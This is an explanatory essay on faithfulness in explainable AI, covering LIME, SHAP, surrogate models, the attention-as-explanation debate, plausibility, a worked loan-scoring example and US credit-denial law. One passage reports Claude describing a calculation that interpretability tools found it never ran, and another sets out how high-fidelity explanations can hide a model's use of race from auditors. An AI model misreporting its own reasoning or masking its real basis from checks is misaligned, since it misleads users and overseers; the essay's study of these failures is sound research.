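# Faithfulness in explainable AI: why explanations must match the model, how the match is tested, and what happens to trust when it fails

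## What it means to explain a model, and to explain it faithfully

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people how a model reached its output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision, a label on a photograph or a paragraph of text. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced the output. Interest in explaining AI systems predates the term. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already included a component for explanations, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025).

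Programmers specify how ordinary software behaves, but modern AI models get their behaviour from training. Developers set up a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit the data. Nobody decides what any single number means. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writes that engineers who look inside a model find "vast matrices of billions of numbers". The count can now run to trillions. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement (2026). *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) contrasts neural networks with decision trees, an older kind of model in which every node is a rule that a person can read. It is far harder to tell what a node or a layer in a neural network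 stands for. The companies that build the largest models have the same trouble, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading lab now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

Such a model is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and she thinks it would be perfectly readable if the company published it.

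People want explanations for different reasons. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four groups. Developers look for faults to fix. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, have to decide what to do with an output. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, check a system for fairness, robustness and compliance with regulations. Subjects, such as patients and customers, are affected by the decision and may want to contest it. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, gives examples of the questions people ask. A domain expert may ask whether a prediction accords with domain knowledge, while an affected person may ask what could change the outcome. Sometimes the law requires an explanation before a model can be used, and Amodei gives mortgage assessment as a case where opacity prevents AI from being used.

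*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that used these methods, found that machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, and that explanations of single predictions mostly served to audit models before release. Few explanations reached the public at first. Unlike an engineer, a loan applicant who doubts an explanation cannot run the model again to check it.

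### A loan model

One very small model will serve as an example throughout. A bank uses it to score loan applications, and it has three yes/no features:

- A: a missed payment in the applicant's credit file
- B: the same missed payment in the bank's own records
- D: a short job history

The denial score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.2 if D is present. An applicant with A, B and D scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the bank denies the loan. An applicant with none of them scores 0.1. Having the missed payment on record twice raises the score no more than having it on record once.

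Nobody needs XAI to understand a formula this short, but it is a useful example because a reader can check any explanation against it. Nobody can do that with a model that has trillions of parameters.

### The forms an explanation can take

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate XAI, defines an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms a human can understand. Reasoning is the process that led from a particular input to its output. Functioning covers the model's internal workings and data structures. Behaviour is how the model operates overall, which an observer can study from inputs and outputs without examining its internals. The definition is deliberately broad and includes both local explanations, which concern a single prediction,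 and global ones, which concern the whole model.

The most common type in their survey is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance to one output. LIME and SHAP dominate the discussion.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method makes many altered copies of one input, each with some parts switched off, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model to those results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L is the mismatch between g and f in the neighbourhood π of the input, and Ω is the complexity of g. In their illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows the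 doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP gives each feature a value equal to the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. These values, plus the output before any features are added, sum exactly to the model's output.

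In the loan example, the calculation starts from an applicant with none of the three features, who scores 0.1. (SHAP itself starts from the model's average prediction, but a fixed starting applicant keeps the arithmetic short.) A, B and D can be added in six orders. Whichever of A and B is added first raises the score by 0.6, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 0.3, its average contribution. D always adds 0.2, so its attribution is 0.2. The three attributions and the starting 0.1 sum to 0.9, the score of an applicant with all three features.

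In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace such results to the assumptions behind them. The even split between A and B follows from the symmetry requirement that interchangeable features receive equal shares. The choice of starting point matters at least as much. If the starting point is an applicant who already has A, with a score of 0.7, the same denial gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for D. Both sets of numbers are correct, but for different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should report those assumptions too. The exact calculation needs every subset of the features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so software estimates the values by sampling.

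A heatmap is an attribution shown as a picture, with the important pixels or words in stronger colour. When Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find the patches responsible, and it highlighted the fretboard. This is informative, but a heatmap marks only where the important parts of the input are. Rudin presents two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

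A rationale picks out the features that mattered, without attaching numbers to them. For a film review that a model labels negative, it might be the words "dull from the start". For the loan denial, it might be A and B.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and presented as its explanation, such as a short list of rules that reproduces most of a bank's decisions. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the complex model. A surrogate can have high fidelity and still misdescribe how the complex model reaches its outputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history, without explicitly using race. Both features correlate with race in the data she knows of, so a surrogate that predicts arrest from race could be fairly accurate while misdescribing the computation. She thinks something similar happened when the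 news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. In her view, that conclusion did not follow.

Explanations can also be text. In some systems, a second component trained on human-written explanations writes a sentence about the first component's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that such training rewards convincing text but does not guarantee that it is faithful. Chatbots explain their own answers when a user asks. Anthropic researchers examined a case in which Claude, the company's model, described a calculation it had supposedly run. One of them, Josh Batson, told Fortune (2025) that their tools for tracing the model's internals revealed "no evidence at all" of that calculation.

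All of these are normally post hoc explanations, produced for a model that was built without one. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, which serves as its own explanation. Rudin gives a complete example. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm found these rules, and on data from Broward County, Florida, they have about the same error rates as COMPAS, which uses 130 factors. Lundberg and Lee, whose own method is post hoc, agree that the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

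### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model, and most later work repeats this definition. "Reasoning" here means whatever computation led to the output, and does not imply that the model thinks. Lyu and colleagues call the definition loose and note that the field still has no consistent formal one. Researchers tend to define faithfulness through whichever test they use.

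Two denial letters show the difference. Suppose the applicant who scored 0.9 receives this:

> Every application starts at 0.1. A missed payment in your credit file or our records added 0.6. Your short job history added 0.2.

That is faithful. It matches the formula term by term, including the "or". Now suppose the letter reads:

> Every application starts at 0.1. Your short job history added 0.6. The missed payment in your credit file added 0.1, and the one in our records added 0.1.

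The numbers again sum to 0.9, and the letter mentions only features that the model uses. It is still unfaithful because it swaps the weights of the job history and the missed payment. Believing the letter, an applicant would stay in the same job until the history was no longer short, expecting a score of 0.3 but getting 0.7. Martens and colleagues give a cruder example from credit scoring, in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it.

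Many explanations fall between these letters. The SHAP numbers for the same denial summarize the formula fairly, but they leave out the "or", so a reader could easily conclude that clearing the credit file alone would lower the score by 0.3, when it would not change the score at all. Rudin argues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in a post hoc explanation, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model redundant. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across tasks or regions of inputs.

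A model's design does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. An account of what information a model contains can also be correct without explaining why the model gave a particular answer. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words even though neither was relevant to the task.

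### Faithful explanations of bad models

An explanation's correctness is separate from the model's. Nauta and colleagues use the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to explain that a model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, which a faithful explanation should then show.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version. It did worse on the original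 test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that generalized less well.

They also deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model at first, and three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The study was small and had no comparison group that saw misleading explanations. But the researchers knew the real reason for the predictions because they had planted it, so this is a fairly clear case of a faithful explanation reducing misplaced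 trust.

The loan example shows the same separation. Suppose a short job history has no connection with repayment. A faithful letter still has to list it at 0.2, because the model still adds 0.2. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". A faithful explanation answers the first but may leave the second completely open. They note that applicants and experienced data scientists easily confuse the two.

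All this makes a strange-looking explanation hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues imagine a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, with an explanation that gives most of the weight to "the" and "a" and little to "awesome" or "great". Perhaps the model really does rely on "the" and "a", because of some accident in its training data. Or it relies on "awesome" and "great", as it should, and the explanation is unfaithful. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which.

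## How a faithful explanation differs from a convincing one

Someone reading an explanation of a model usually has little to judge it by except how sensible it looks. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable or convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many researchers confused plausibility with faithfulness, and that most papers did not specify which one they were after. Inconsistent terms added to the confusion, as different papers had used "fidelity", "transparency", "accountability" and "descriptive accuracy" for roughly the same idea as faithfulness.

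They thought it was dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may give legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction, and nothing in the explanation will reveal the mistake.

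Faithfulness also differs from truthfulness, which *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) defines as agreement with external facts or with the source material. It differs too from stability, which means that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. A stable method can still make the same mistake every time.

### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both, or neither. The table below uses the denied applicant from the loan example, who has all three features and a score of 0.9. We again assume that a short job history is unrelated to repayment, and that the bank's loan officers know this.

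| Explanation | Content of the letter | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | The missed payment, which is in both records, added 0.6 | The denial must be right |
| Faithful but implausible | The short job history added 0.2 | The explanation software is broken |
| Plausible but unfaithful | The missed payment in the credit file added 0.6, and the bank's own record of it added nothing | Clearing the credit file will lower the score to 0.3 |
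| Unfaithful and implausible | The short job history added 0.6, and the missed payment added 0.2 | The model badly overrates job history |

An applicant who believes the plausible but unfaithful letter and clears the credit file still scores 0.9, because the bank's own record is enough to add the 0.6. The applicant has no reason to doubt the letter until then.

Even a faithful and plausible explanation can mislead people. The missed payment it cites may be a clerical error, and people are more likely to accept an output that comes with a sensible reason, whether or not the output is correct. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) calls plausible explanations of wrong outputs "misleading explanations", and its argument applies even when those explanations are faithful.

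An explanation depends on both the model and the method, so a fault in either could have produced the implausible letters, or the review explanation that favoured "the" and "a". Generating more explanations with the same method may not show which is at fault, since the method could repeat its error for every applicant.

To tell a fault in the explanation from a fault in the model, someone has to know or control one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME on their husky model because they had deliberately trained the model to rely on snow. A loan officer who reads that the short job history added 0.6 could run the model again with a longer one. The score would fall by only 0.2, so the 0.6 is an error in the letter, not in the model. Picking the method that gives the most sensible-looking explanations would be a poor substitute for such checks because, if the model has a real fault,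 it favours the method that hides it.

### Why human judgement cannot score faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to use people's opinions of an explanation to score its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Others can only judge its plausibility, meaning whether it resembles the reasons they would have given.

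The same objection applies to a common shortcut, in which people mark the important words or image regions in advance and researchers score explanations by how much they overlap with those marks. The marks show what the model should have used. When the model makes a mistake for a bad reason, a faithful explanation should show that reason, so it will score poorly.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out measuring faithfulness by whether people do better at a task when they see the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights, reject the others, and make better decisions. The highlights are useful, but none of them accurately describes what the model did. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, but any correlation between good-looking explanations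 and correct outputs will improve users' results in the same way.

Their remaining guidelines are to state which property a study evaluates, and to test supposedly interpretable models by the same standards as any others.

### What existing tests assume

If people cannot score faithfulness directly, researchers need an indirect test. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind the existing tests.

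The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. A surrogate model is likewise unfaithful if its outputs differ from those of the model it explains, which is the idea behind fidelity scores.

The Prediction Assumption holds that when a single model receives two similar inputs, matching decisions indicate similar reasoning and different decisions indicate different reasoning. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs that receive the same decision. Stability tests rely on this assumption. They are better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones, because one failure is enough to count against a method, while a proof that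 it works would have to cover a vast number of inputs.

Under the Linearity Assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. This assumption lets a researcher test a heatmap by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes.

The loan model breaks the Linearity Assumption. Removing either A or B alone leaves the denied applicant's score at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0.3. A researcher who deleted one feature at a time would conclude that the missed payment was irrelevant, although it accounts for most of the score.

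### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

The Model Assumption also fails, and this matters more in practice because so many methods aim for fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a model's output on every case in the data and still name a feature the model does not use.

Their example has two features, x1 and x2. The value of x1 comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x2 always equals x1. The correct answer is 1 if x2 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. The model and its explanation are:

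- Model: B(x1, x2) = 1 if x2 ≥ 0, otherwise 0
- Explanation: E(x1, x2) = 1 if x1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Lakkaraju and Bastani define the fidelity of an explanation E to a model B as 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the average disagreement between E and B over the data. Here the model uses only whether x2 ≥ 0, while the explanation uses whether x1 ≥ 0. Because x1 and x2 are always equal, the model and the explanation agree on every case, so L(E, B) is 0 and fidelity is a perfect 1. But in their setting, x2 is a feature that people want the model to avoid, such as race, and x1 is one that they want it to use. The explanation therefore makes the model look acceptable when it isn't.

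An artificial case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 would expose the error, because the explanation gives 1 and the model gives 0. Fidelity is an average over cases that occur, and this one never does, so collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the mismatch.

The unfaithful but plausible loan letter works the same way. Suppose every past applicant had a missed payment in both records or in neither. A surrogate that adds 0.6 for A and ignores B then reproduces every past score. It gives the wrong score only when someone clears one record but not the other, which a reader of the letter might do.

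Real features seldom coincide perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. Call an explanation acceptable if it includes the features people want and leaves out the ones they forbid. An acceptable but misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model exists whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is the error of the best explanation when it can use any feature. ε_R is how much the best acceptable model disagrees with the original model, and ε_A is the extra error from requiring the explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too. The right-hand side, ε₊, is how much disagreement the reader will tolerate. If L(E, B), ε_R and ε_A are 1%, 2% and 1%, the left-hand side is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6%, and a reader who tolerates 6% can be misled. The terms are small when the forbidden features can be inferred from others, as race may be from a postcode.

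They then built such a case from records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail. Their model used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. One explanation used the jail terms and missed court dates but not race or gender, and its fidelity on new cases was 98.2%. Another, which included all four features, reached 98.9%. Nobody could have identified the misleading explanation from those scores, and most of the law students who saw only that misleading explanation said they would trust the model. Rudin objected to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS because a surrogate's use of race does not prove that the model uses it. The bail example shows that a model can also use race when its surrogate does not.

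### The attention debate

Attention weights seemed to avoid these problems because they come from inside the model. In the models at the centre of the debate, a network processes the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention component gives each hidden state h_t a weight α_t, and the weights sum to 1. The model makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t.

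In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights behave as a faithful explanation should. They first ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One ranked words by gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and the other by how much the output changes when the word is removed. On their scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For film reviews, attention's average score was 0.37 against gradients and about 0.30 against removal. For newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both averages were below 0.15. The gradient and removal rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

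They also kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. In one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01, still a confident negative. Randomly shuffling the weights in this review typically changed the output by 0.006. Across the text-classification datasets, they could often find weights almost as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They concluded that a heatmap that showed "waste" as the reason was misleading.

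There were exceptions. When the model correctly detected diabetes in hospital records, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis. Attention also agreed much better with gradients (about 0.65 for film reviews) in a simpler model that processed each word separately. The mismatch in the more complex network therefore probably arises because the hidden state at "waste" already contains information from the words around it, so a weight on that state is not really a weight on the word.

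Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, independently of those parameters. This gave them great freedom, but it did not show that any actual model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first false.

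They offered four tests of their own:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal weights for every word. On two news datasets, accuracy (measured by F1, where 1 is perfect) hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention was doing almost nothing there, so they discarded both as evidence for either side.
- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little for short film-review sentences, but a lot for hospital records without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights for those records less impressive.
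- They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews its F1 rose from 0.863 with equal weights to 0.905, and on diabetes from 0.404 to 0.753.
- They trained complete models to imitate the original's outputs while using different attention. This worked: the new models were as accurate as the originals and had substantially different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found.

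When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave these imitators' weights to the simpler model, it usually did badly. Its F1 on film reviews fell to 0.700, well below its score with equal weights, although the anaemia records were an exception. They took this as evidence that ordinary training puts something meaningful into attention. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. A word whose weight helps a different model is informative about the task, but the original model's output may not have depended on that word.

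The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with the same outputs can have different attention weights, and wrote that this should make anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights hesitate. They still defended attention as a source of plausible explanations and partial insight. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and word removal are not the ground truth, and that the attention component might never produce their altered weights.

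*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the large literature that followed. In one experiment it describes, removing the words ranked highest by attention changed decisions less often than removing those ranked highest by gradients. Whether attention worked as an explanation also depended on the task. For instance, attention in larger language models tracked grammatical structure quite well, which helps to explain the model in general but not why it made one particular decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why anyone should use attention as an explanation when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist.

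Researchers still use attention, but more cautiously. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, then removes the highest-scoring sentences to check whether the predictions change. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use words they have been told to avoid, found that attention to the words "Do not" was the same whether or not the model followed the instruction. It warns that attention weights show where information is routed but do not directly indicate its use.

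### Degrees of faithfulness

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the two sides relied on different assumptions. Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of the same decision within one model, which relies on the Prediction Assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole models with matching outputs, which is closer to the Model Assumption. Under either assumption, the usual procedure was to find a counterexample and declare the method unfaithful.

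Jacovi and Goldberg expected this procedure to find every method unfaithful, since every explanation loses some information. A yes/no verdict would therefore reject even methods that are good enough for a particular job, so they proposed judging faithfulness by degree.

In the loan model, the degree of faithfulness can depend on the inputs. For an applicant with A and D but not B, SHAP gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to D, which matches the formula, and clearing the credit file would lower the score by 0.6. For an applicant with all three features, SHAP splits the 0.6 between A and B, and so doesn't show that either one alone would add the full 0.6. An auditor who knew this could rely on the explanations for applicants with one record of a missed payment and be careful with the others. Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness when nobody knows the formula.

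### Whether explanations should aim to be plausible

Many researchers and practitioners treat plausibility as a goal in its own right. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 68 of 181 papers that proposed a new explanation method and tested it quantitatively used plausibility as a measure, making it the most common one. In a separate study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% chose a method for its plausibility.

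The critique recommends dropping plausibility as a criterion. A plausibility score compares the explanation with what people would have said, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation matches how the model works. People and models reach decisions differently, and there is no reason a human explanation should be correct for a model. Explanations can also be understandable without being plausible. If a model identifies a bee from the flower it is sitting on, a heatmap with a caption naming the flower makes this clear, although no biologist would accept the flower as a reason for the identification.

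The critique's other main argument concerns decisions that people make with a model's help. People hope that a person and a model together will do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. The critique proves that this cannot happen if explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong outputs. For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70%, and the doctor accepts 60% of the model's suggestions whether or not they are right. Together they are right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. To do better, the doctor has to accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones, so explanations need to be less plausible when the model is wrong. The critique therefore allows plausibility as an intermediate step, provided that developers tie it to something useful, such as the correctness of the output.

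Explanations can meet that condition without being faithful. Those from Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system do, because they show words when the answer is right and punctuation when it is wrong. The problem doesn't arise in the critique, which starts from the assumption that the explanations are already reasonably faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soon decided that faithfulness was not enough either. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they examined models in which a selector picks out some words from a text and a predictor gives the answer after seeing only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input.

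But the selector can make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. It might pick words near the beginning of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative", so that the predictor needs only their positions. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. They tested for it by training another classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For film reviews, this classifier was right 69% of the time with one well-known method and 54% with another, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information was in the pattern of positions, but it does not prove that the predictors used it.

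A selector, which chooses the words passed to a predictor, can mislead readers even when those words look reasonable. In one example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "disappointed" only that it was so short. Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and changing it to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. If the selector has learned to imitate human explanations, it may pass on "disappointed" instead. The predictor then receives only that word, and the reader cannot tell that the decision depended on "Iran".

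More plausible explanations would not fix this, since "disappointed" is already plausible. In their view, readers want to understand a decision, and a system designed to persuade them serves a different interest. They propose aligned faithfulness, which requires an explanation to be faithful and to mean what its readers take it to mean. The SHAP values of 0.3 for A and 0.3 for B are correct as averages but do not meet the second requirement, because applicants will not read them as averages.

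Readers might take highlighted words as a summary on which the model based its decision, or as evidence for a decision it had already made. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a design that guarantees only the second, more modest claim. The model makes a prediction from the full text, the selector picks some words, and the system checks that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. This rules out coded messages, because the selection comes after the decision. It still might not reveal the role of "Iran". If "disappointed" alone also produces a negative prediction, it passes the check, and a reader who takes it for the whole reason will be wrong.

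## Why faithfulness is put first, and the case against

Researchers who separate faithfulness from plausibility often put faithfulness first. They may mean that it is necessary, so an unfaithful explanation fails however clear or convincing it is. They may instead mean that it is the most important quality and should take priority over brevity and clarity when they conflict. Faithfulness is not sufficient, because a complete list of a neural network's parameters describes the model perfectly but explains nothing. Most of the arguments for putting faithfulness first show only that it is necessary, and only for some uses.

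### Explanations as evidence

The most common argument is short:

1. People who debug or audit a model, contest its decisions or want to know what to change use the explanation as evidence of how the model works.
2. An unfaithful explanation is false evidence of how the model works.
3. So an explanation for any of these uses has to be faithful.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give two examples of how an unfaithful explanation can mislead people. A doctor who uses one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence could rely on the wrong grounds. A developer who uses one to find out why a model made a mistake could correct the wrong thing.

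The loan model shows how each use fails. Suppose the bank denies every application that scores above 0.5. A missed payment in either record is then enough for a denial, with a score of 0.7, but a short job history alone scores only 0.3.

An unfaithful explanation can misdirect debugging. Suppose the bank finds that many of the people it turns away would have repaid, because the model gives 0.6 to one missed payment, which is far too much. A developer reads an explanation that wrongly gives 0.6 to the job history and 0.2 to the missed payment, and deletes the job history from the model. The denied applicant's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the bank goes on denying exactly the same people as before.

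Suppose an auditor is checking a bank's loan model. The bank has promised its regulator that the model will ignore the bank's own payment records, which are full of clerical errors. The auditor passes the model because the explanation attributes the whole 0.6 to the credit file and nothing to the bank's records. But the model does use those records, so the next applicant, who has a clean credit file and one wrong entry in the bank's records, scores 0.7 and is refused a loan.

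An applicant who wants to contest a denial may have two errors to dispute. Her employer reported the wrong starting date, and the missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name. Disputes take time and paperwork, so she starts with the job history, because the letter attributes 0.6 of her score to it. The bank corrects the date, her score falls to 0.7, and the denial stands. If she had cleared the payment from both records, the score would have been 0.3.

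The same letter is no help to an applicant who accepts the records and only wants to know when to reapply. As before, he waits until his job history is no longer short and still scores 0.7.

The argument holds up fairly well, but it has limits. Only the particular claim that a person relies on has to be true. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses the bank's own records can learn that from the SHAP values, both 0.3, even though those values mislead an applicant. A false explanation also does less harm to someone who can test it. The developer could rerun last month's applications after the change and see that the decisions were the same, but neither applicant could run such a test.

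Explanations are not always used as evidence. Martens and colleagues list five purposes for them, including getting people to accept an AI system and keeping customers satisfied with individual decisions. An unfaithful explanation might serve either of these purposes well. Faithfulness is therefore necessary only for some purposes, and a company that wants only acceptance has no practical need for it until someone discovers that its explanations are unfaithful.

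### What an expert's agreement shows

A loan officer reads in an explanation that a missed payment added 0.6 to a score, and she agrees that missed payments should count heavily. Unless the explanation is faithful, she has learned only that the software produces explanations she agrees with, not that the model treats missed payments much as she would. An expert's agreement with an explanation therefore can't count in the model's favour until someone has established that the explanation is faithful.

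Suppose 50 of 100 models rely on sensible features and 50 on senseless ones, and an expert approves every model whose explanation looks sensible. If the explanation method is perfectly faithful, she approves only the 50 sensible models. If it is faithful for only 80% of the senseless models and makes the other 20% look sensible, she also approves 10 senseless models, so 83% of her 60 approvals are correct. If it makes every model look sensible, she approves all 100 and half of her approvals are correct, the same result as approving every model without reading the explanations.

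Ribeiro and colleagues could judge the explanation by what they knew about the husky model, because they had planted the model's fault themselves. An expert's knowledge of lending provides little information about what a particular network has learned.

This argument is for checking faithfulness first, because an explanation that looks right can support the conclusion that the model is right only if the explanation is faithful. That does not make faithfulness the most important quality, just as a laboratory checks its scales before weighing anything even though accurate scales are not its purpose.

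### Denial letters in US law

For some decisions, the law requires faithful explanations. A US lender that denies credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons, a requirement that dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, publishes the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

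Under the same text, faithfulness takes priority over plausibility. A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of their car has to give that as the reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

But it does not require a complete account. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, though according to the interpretation, giving more than four is unlikely to help. No single method is required for choosing them, and banks have proposed their own.

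For the loan applicant with all three features, a notice that named the missed payment and the short job history would meet the standard without giving any weights. The bank could produce the same notice from the faulty explanation that swaps the two weights, and nobody would see the error. If the notice gave only one reason, the faulty explanation would name the job history and leave out the missed payment, which would break the rule. US law therefore requires less than a fully faithful explanation, but the reasons in the notice must still be faithful to the model.

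Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement to two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which only works if they cannot replace the real reason with a harmless one. Congress also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve or correct an error.

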